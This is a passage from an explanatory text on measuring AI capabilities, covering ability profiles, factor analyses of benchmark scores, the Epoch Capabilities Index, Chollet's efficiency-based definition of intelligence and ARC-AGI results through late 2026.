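The calculation assumes that knowledge can't make up for weak reasoning, but some abilities can replace each other. In the supplement to their article, Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. If knowledge could fully replace reasoning in the calculation, only the average margin over the demands would matter. That margin is one level for both models, so both would succeed 83 per cent of the time. To predict anything from a profile, we therefore need to know how the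 abilities combine.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues let a simple program learn this from data. For each model, the program used the model's results on some questions, and those questions' ratings on the 19 scales, to estimate its chance of success on others. They compared this program with two that worked from the text of the question. One was a language model they had trained for the purpose, and the other used a numerical summary of the words.

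To score the predictions, imagine picking at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The score is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These are the averages, from a 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues:

| What the program used | Questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks |
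|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 |

The ratings did no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but their score dropped less on new ones. It fell to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks, where the other two programs' scores fell considerably more. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

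Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy as about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the method's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

These results support the rating scales more directly than they support the profiles, because the program never used the 18 ability scores. In *Scales++*, another team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) later used 16 of the scales to choose a small but varied sample of questions. With 0.25 per cent of the questions on a public leaderboard, they estimated models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points.

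### Larger models and reasoning models

The profiles differ in their relative strengths as well as in their overall level. Larger models score higher on knowledge, and small models score low on it even when a stronger model has helped to train them. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, do better at logic and quantitative reasoning. Even quite small reasoning models do better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds, though the last result is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it.

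A single score would show that larger models and reasoning models both improve, but not that they improve at different things.

The profiles are already old, since the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024. Microsoft mentions similar gains for GPT-5, which came out in 2025. The best models in the study had a fair chance of success at level 5, but the collection has very few good questions at that level or above. Some of these models' scores therefore come from extending the curve beyond the data, and today's models would need harder questions.

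### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also measures abilities separately, but then adds up the scores. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matches the adult in all ten scores 100 per cent.

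| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storing memories means neither model could learn something in one session and recall it in a later one, such as the name of a person it met the day before. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. Yet under equal weights, a system could score zero for storing memories and still earn nine points for speed.

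The objection applies to every total below 100, because a total of 57, for example, could describe a system that is mediocre at everything or one that is excellent at some things and helpless at others. It doesn't apply to a total of 100, which requires full marks in all ten abilities, so the choice of weights affects only the distance to AGI, not the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly credits the definition with taking its list of abilities from an established theory that AI developers can't revise to suit themselves, but points out that the weights and the method of adding up the scores are still choices.

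Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula is

average = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, in which a strength fully offsets a weakness. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

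| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Mean over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58 per cent for GPT-5, though the ten published scores add up to 57. Fourati prefers the figures in the bottom row, which put GPT-5 much further from AGI.

But the 16 per cent for GPT-5 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1 per cent would give GPT-5 about 39 per cent. The preferred figure of 24 per cent has the same problem, so it is no less arbitrary than the average it was meant to replace.

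The choice of average also affects how fast progress appears to be. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 per cent and the geometric mean from about 15 to 54 per cent.

Averages can also hide differences in which questions systems fail. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that of two systems with the same average, one may fail only on the hardest questions and the other only on trivial ones. The paper proposes a formula that measures generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. This formula can't replace a measure of ability, because it rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond as more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 4.

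### Who chooses the dimensions

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on people. Zhou and colleagues drew on studies of humans, animals and machines, and avoided assuming that AI abilities are organised like human ones. Their preprint argues that working memory and processing speed, though meaningful for people, are not very informative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of the total score. Without them, GPT-5 would score 62.5 per cent instead of 57.

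Human choices shaped both lists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that all such lists are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. They call theirs a catalogue and expect to add to it.

They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one but not of the other. This is a weaker condition than independence. Across the 16,108 questions, most pairs of demands have low or moderate correlations, but the demand for forming new concepts correlates above 0.8 with the demands for logic and for critical thinking. Six of the 19 ratings predict success almost as well as all 19, with prediction scores 0.01 to 0.03 lower on average.

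These findings suggest some overlap, but they are about the questions, not the models answering them. Exam questions that require difficult logic may also tend to require new concepts, whatever the abilities of the people taking the exam. Researchers use factor analysis to study the separate issue of whether models that are good at one thing are also good at others.

### Why the lists leave out the body

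Neither list includes any bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". An earlier version of the human theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and the control of movement. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the six that are physical or sensory. The closest thing to a bodily skill in their list is moving a pointer on a screen, which is a small part of the score for speed.

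Zhou and colleagues had a more practical reason. They were testing language models, so they used only written questions. They list robotics among the areas their scales don't yet cover. They do rate spatial and physical reasoning, but a model can answer a written question about how to catch a ball without being able to catch one.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for dexterity, so a robot that could repair a boiler would score no higher for its manual skill. To someone who thinks that intelligence depends on having a body, this assumes away the point in dispute. Manual skill would be easier to add to the General Scales, because a new rubric would leave the existing scores unchanged. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has a fixed total of 100 points, so a new ability would have to take points from the others.

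### What a profile implies about scaling

An ability profile describes one system at one time and doesn't include the resources that went into that system. To learn about scaling, researchers have to compare the profiles of several systems whose resources they know.

Zhou and colleagues did this for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In two families of models, nearly every ability rose with size, but with clearly diminishing returns between the second-largest model and the largest. This is some evidence for sublinear scaling, though it comes from only nine models.

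Diminishing returns to size also don't show that returns to computing power as a whole are diminishing, because size is only one resource. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters answered 74.8 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with 68.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than twelve times as large. The reasoning model had been trained on the output of a much stronger model, and it could write up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while Llama was limited to 2,000.

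The result also depends on what a level means. Zhou and colleagues designed their levels as a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But they spaced the levels by a rule of thumb, in which about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and so on. By that rule, about 1,000 times as many people can answer a question at level 3 as at level 6.

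Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds one level to an ability. The ability then grows logarithmically when measured in levels, which is strongly sublinear. But it grows in proportion to size when measured by how few people could do as well, because each level is meant to be ten times rarer than the one below. The researchers based this rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the other scales without testing it, so neither measure is firm enough to settle how ability grows with size.

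The percentage from Hendrycks and colleagues is even less suited to measuring growth, because its maximum is set at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 could not have raised its successors' mathematics scores.

With ability profiles, researchers can measure how each ability scales separately. For an intelligence explosion, the most important ability would be skill at AI research, and neither list measures it directly. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, because a machine can't grade them reliably. That rules out most open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did worst.

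## Do AI test scores reduce to one number?

Zhou and colleagues score 18 abilities separately, but if the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding, law and chemistry, one number could replace most of those scores with little loss of information. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same statistical tools to AI benchmarks. Most find one dominant dimension, but they disagree about what it is.

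### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together. Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, with these correlations:

| | Algebra | Coding | Chemistry | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
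| Chemistry | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Summaries | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A single hidden variable, called a factor, could produce all six correlations. Suppose each score depends partly on this factor and partly on causes that affect only that test. A test's correlation with the factor is its loading, and

correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

Loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for coding, 0.7 for chemistry and 0.6 for summaries reproduce the whole table. For example, 0.9 × 0.8 gives the correlation of 0.72 between algebra and coding. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81 per cent for algebra, 36 per cent for summaries and about 58 per cent on average over the four tests.

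One factor could have failed to fit, because its four loadings have to match six correlations. If the correlation between chemistry and summaries were 0.70 instead of 0.42, no set of loadings would match all six, and we would need a second factor.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation between tests, and keep only the factors larger than those in the shuffled data.

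Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variation as possible. This total includes variation specific to individual tests, so the method gives higher percentages. For the table above, it gives 67 per cent instead of 58, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores.

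Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping tests can produce a general factor even if no single capacity causes it. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a general factor that accounts for about half the variation, although no general ability exists.

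### One factor in language models

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. As Krakauer recounts, they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

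*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) found an even stronger factor in scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for more than half the variation in each. The researchers see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

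Krakauer found that the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, the highest share reported, but his sample was the smallest. He gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the possible scores missing. The 90 per cent figure comes from the 19 models that had results on all five core tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science). In 95 per cent of the shuffled copies, the first component accounted for less than about 41 per cent.

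Later models are better at almost everything, but this explains only part of that 90 per cent. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each test, the first component still accounted for 77 per cent, and the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.82 to 0.71.

One pair of tests outside the core five breaks the pattern, with a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. This is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are separate abilities, because it rests on a handful of fairly recent models, and a correlation from so few similar models can easily be near zero by chance. HumanEval's correlation with the older and easier MMLU is above 0.75, even after Krakauer removes the trend over time.

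### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the core tests, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Release date | Models | Variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
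| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the factor peaked while every company relied on larger models and more data. It then weakened as companies began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

The evidence for the decline is weak. The last figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and parallel analysis of the earlier periods never supported a second factor.

The tests may also have caused some of the decline, because correlations fall when models bunch together near the top score. Two tests that measure the same ability, each with a typical random error of 3 points, have a correlation of 0.92 when the models' true abilities typically differ from the average by 10 points. The correlation drops to 0.50 when those abilities typically differ from the average by only 3 points. Between the two middle periods, the average score on Krakauer's five core tests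 rose from 59 to 80 per cent, so some bunching is likely.

Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the ten correlations between the remainders average −0.24, with seven of them negative. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's remainders add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

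Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). These correlations suggest two narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor, though 19 models are too few to confirm them.

### Studies that find several factors

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about the General Scales method, contrasts this result with Ilić's single factor and argues that this kind of analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

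In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, scored very differently on the eight factors. The researchers don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They chose it partly by keeping every factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does, a rule that tends to keep too many factors in small samples.

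Several factors can also be another way of describing a general one. The table gives two sets of loadings for the same four tests.

| Test | General ability | Leaning towards words | Verbal skill | Numerical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

One description has a general ability and a leaning towards words or numbers, while the other has two separate skills and no general ability. To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. Both descriptions give 0.80 for vocabulary and reading, and 0.48 for vocabulary and algebra, so no amount of data on these correlations could show which is right. Maimon and colleagues favour descriptions in which each test depends mainly on a few factors,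 and such descriptions tend to divide a general ability among the separate skills.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on the same data, which covered more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The table shows three of them. The misfit index is 0 when a structure reproduces the correlations perfectly. The prediction score measures how well a structure predicts held-back answers, and is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing.

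| Structure | Misfit | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general factor plus one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A general factor is therefore needed to explain why the benchmarks correlate, but it doesn't account for what is specific to each benchmark. Some questions also resemble one another more than any of the six structures can explain. The 4,000 models provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would, since many are modified copies of a few originals.

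### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the idea of a single dimension to build a running scale of AI progress. Leading models typically reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, as Epoch AI explains, so no single test can compare old models with new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore merges results from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one level of capability and that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

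expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the full set of results.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 130, benchmark B has a difficulty of 150, and s is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73 per cent on A and 27 per cent on B. If a later model is tested only on B and scores 73 per cent, its capability is 160. We can then compare it with an older model tested only on A, if enough other models have been tested on both.

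But suppose a specialist scores 27 per cent on A, which implies a capability of 120, and 73 per cent on B, which implies 160. The formula allows only one number, so it would give about 140, which wrongly predicts 73 per cent on A and 27 per cent on B. Epoch AI therefore warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

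Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. A version of GPT-5 mini that scores about 142 on this scale got 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and later that month *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch's page *Claude Opus 4.5* puts that November 2025 model at 152 and the best score at 173. Scores shift slightly because Epoch recalculates them all as new results come in.

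Averaging benchmark scores is simpler, but it treats all questions as equally hard, as Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. A model like Epoch's accounts for difficulty and gives an interval scale, but it requires extra assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is right, because one could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores.

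Epoch AI acknowledges that other measures need not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to about a doubling of the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, so a steady rise in the index corresponded to exponential growth in task length. The index also has no true zero, so it can't give an elasticity by itself.

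Even a perfect general factor wouldn't mean that all abilities grow at the same rate. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 10, 11 and 12 on another, the correlation between the tests is 1, even though scores on the first rise ten times as fast.

### What one dimension leaves out

The benchmarks rank models in fairly similar orders. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73, according to Epoch AI. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

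Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the index doesn't capture. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component captured about half the variation, well below Krakauer's 90 per cent. Epoch's tests are more varied and include running a simulated factory and operating a computer. The estimate of one half may be somewhat high, because Epoch filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which tends to make results look more regular than they are.

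Parallel analysis gave borderline support for a second component. Models rank high on it if they are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Small differences like these can decide which of two closely matched models ranks first. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its single-number index twice in a week in September 2026.

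| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Although Fable and Astra tied, Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra was better at software tasks and automating workflows. A single number works well for comparing models released years apart, but much less well for this month's leading models.

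### Why the scores might rise together

The simplest explanation for the correlation between scores is that one underlying capacity helps with every test. Another, based on Thomson's argument, is that the tests overlap. Many benchmarks require a model to read English, follow instructions and recall facts from the internet, and these shared demands may make their scores correlate.

Shared growth in data and computing power could also produce the correlation. A company with a larger training budget can improve many skills at once, even unrelated ones. In the table below, a tenfold larger budget raises the average score in both coding and translation by 20 points, and each model scores 10 points above or below that average in each skill.

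| Training budget | Scores of four models (coding, translation) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20), (40, 40) | 0 |
| 10 | (40, 40), (40, 60), (60, 40), (60, 60) | 0 |
| 100 | (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60), (80, 80) | 0 |
| All twelve models | | 0.73 |

Among models with the same budget, skill at coding doesn't predict skill at translation. But across all twelve models, the correlation between the two skills is 0.73. The first principal component accounts for 86 per cent of the variation, so a researcher who didn't know the budgets would find a strong general factor.

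Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

The difference matters for an intelligence explosion. In the deep world, a machine that made its successor better at coding by raising the underlying ability would also make it better at science and planning. Each of those improvements would take separate work in the contingent world. Epoch still expects broad progress there, for as long as developers can afford the data and computing power.

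### How to tell the explanations apart

To check whether one capacity lies behind all the tests, researchers can compare models with equal resources. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages, but the correlation should largely disappear among children of the same age. Reading and vocabulary should stay correlated at any age, because reading teaches words. Similarly, if there is one capacity behind all the tests, models with equal resources should still differ in it, and their scores should still correlate.

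Krakauer's adjustment for release date doesn't settle this, because companies release large and small models in the same month. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, accounted for model size directly. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In his statistical model, size influences several abilities, which determine the test scores apart from measurement error. This model fitted data from the Open LLM Leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted results on unseen tests better than a method based on scaling laws.

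Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rises with model size in much the same way across different architectures and contributors. Together with Kearns's result, this suggests that size causes much of the general factor, but it doesn't show how. A larger model could be better at everything because it has more of one general capacity, or because it has more room for many separate skills.

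Researchers could separate these two possibilities by training a model further on one skill, such as coding, and testing whether it improves at unrelated ones. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence that such gains are limited, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if training one skill improved the rest. But this is not conclusive, because specialised training might still have broad effects.

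If the general factor comes from what benchmarks have in common, it should predict little about scores on a test without those shared features. Unusual tests can help check this. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which fits the idea of one capacity. But for one of the three tests, which involves completing visual patterns, the correlation was only 0.09.

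The low figure may reflect trouble with images rather than a separate kind of reasoning. On another of the tests, a hidden-object game, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 with a text description added. Neither correlation is precise, because each covers at most ten models.

### Realist and pluralist readings

How people interpret these results also depends on their view of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two broad positions. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that it consists of many capacities, each tied to a context, which no universal measure can capture. Many researchers fall in between, and often don't state their position.

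| Finding | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve on many tests | Models are approaching general intelligence | Developers are getting better at their own benchmarks |
| A new ability seems to appear suddenly | Growth in scale has produced a real leap | A pass mark makes gradual progress look sudden |
| Models fail at a simple task | Engineers need to add a missing component | The model works in a fundamentally different way from a person |

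Both sides can also explain the factor studies. A realist can treat the general factor as a sign of the universal capacity, and the smaller factors as differences in how well each system implements it. A pluralist can attribute the general factor to shared training data and to the tests people chose. Krakauer's data support one significant factor, yet he concludes that AI is developing into a "society of minds" and recommends less emphasis on general intelligence.

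Oldenburg and colleagues say that more data can settle some of these disagreements but not others. Whether an ant and a person who find their way home are solving the same problem depends partly on how we describe them, but experiments can test whether training a model to write code also makes it better at chemistry. If such gains were large across many unrelated skills, pluralists would have to explain why separate capacities improve together. If the gains were consistently small, realists could still believe in an ideal form of intelligence, but they would have little reason to think that today's benchmark scores measure it.

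## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

The factor studies all start from test scores, which measure skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can raise its skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for many other things. A chess program may be unable to learn anything else, in which case Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who made it.

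Two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

### The formula

intelligence = average, over every task in the scope, of w × θ × GD / (P + E)

- The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems.
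- w is the value that person places on being skilled at the task.
- θ is the level of skill the system reaches.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that training does not give away. It is 0 if the simplest rule that works best in training also works in the test, and close to 1 if that rule is almost no help.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution's information that the system has before it starts.
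- E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives while learning, as a multiple of the information in the solution. Information that the system already has doesn't count.

The "solution" here is the shortest program that reaches the given level of skill. Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. His full version also averages over the different courses of training a system might receive.

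Suppose the solution to a task contains 1,000 bits of information, and the value of the task and the skill reached are both 1. Training leaves 600 of those bits undetermined, and two systems each start with 200.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Score | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.6 / 6.0 = 0.1 |

System B received 5,800 bits of relevant information about a 1,000-bit solution. The total can exceed 1,000 bits because a slow learner fails to absorb much of what it sees, and the formula counts repeated information again if the system hasn't yet absorbed it. Both systems end up equally skilled, but System A is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

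### Why more data can lower the score

Suppose a system reaches a skill of 0.5 with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.4. Its score is 0.5. The developers give it much more data, which raises its experience to 2.8 and its skill to 0.9. If its priors and the generalisation difficulty of 0.6 stay the same, its score falls to 0.9 × 0.6 / 3.0, or 0.18. The score falls further if the extra data closely resemble the test, because that lowers the generalisation difficulty.

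More experience raises the score only if skill rises fast enough to make up for it. For system B, one per cent more experience would have to raise skill by about 0.97 per cent to keep the score level. If skill scales sublinearly with data, longer training will therefore eventually lower measured intelligence, even as the system gets better at the task.

A machine can score low on the formula and still be very capable. A learner that needs ten times as much data can reach the same skill wherever data are plentiful, and Good's feedback loop requires only skill at designing machines. Low efficiency would slow that loop mainly where new data are expensive or slow to collect.

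### One number within a scope

Legg and Hutter average over every computable environment, whereas Chollet requires the user to state a scope. The choice of scope can change how systems rank. Suppose system C scores 1.0 on grid puzzles and 0.1 on composing melodies, while system D scores 0.7 on both. C ranks first if the scope includes only puzzles. If it includes both tasks with equal weight, D ranks first, with an average of 0.7 to C's 0.55. If melodies count a quarter as much as puzzles, C ranks first again.

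Once the scope and the values are fixed, the result is still a single number. Chollet's proposal changes what that number measures, but it doesn't remove the need for weights.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly. The score also depends somewhat on the choice of reference machine, though less for complicated solutions, where a fixed number of extra bits barely changes the proportions.

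Computing power does not appear in the formula, so a system that learned a game from one example after a year of calculation could get an excellent score. Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately.

### From the formula to the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that is now version 1 of a series of tests called ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests.

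A version 1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that coloured blocks fall to the bottom, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Version 2, from 2025, keeps this format but uses more complex rules.

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level at launch was

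(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25 per cent on the level, and its score falls to 1 per cent if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves is not penalised.

The designers try to hold priors constant by making tasks that require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and can be counted. They keep many of the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. But the tests only partly match the formula.

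| Term in the formula | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Percentage of puzzles solved | Levels completed |
| Generalisation difficulty | New rules make it high, but nobody measures it | New games make it high, but nobody measures it |
| Priors | Tasks need only core knowledge, but systems may have much more | The same |
| Experience with the task | A few examples | The score counts every action |
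| Experience in earlier training | Not counted | Not counted |

ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each run, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the relationship between cost and performance a key measure of efficiency. Cost is sensible to report, but it measures computing rather than earlier learning, and the formula includes only the latter.

### Scores in late 2026

AI models now score near the top of all three tests. The AI scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as they stood in late November 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the human results for the first two versions. The costs come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and are for models that scored somewhat below the record.

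| Version | Human result | Highest AI score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% (several models) | $0.02 per puzzle for 89.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| 2 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | $0.04 per puzzle for 61.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| 3 | People solved every game | 100% (GPT-6.2) | About $19,000 for the whole set, for 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

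Version 3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public demonstrations, so that $19,000 covered at most 110 hidden games, or at least $170 per game for the AI. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also estimates that electricity equal to the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

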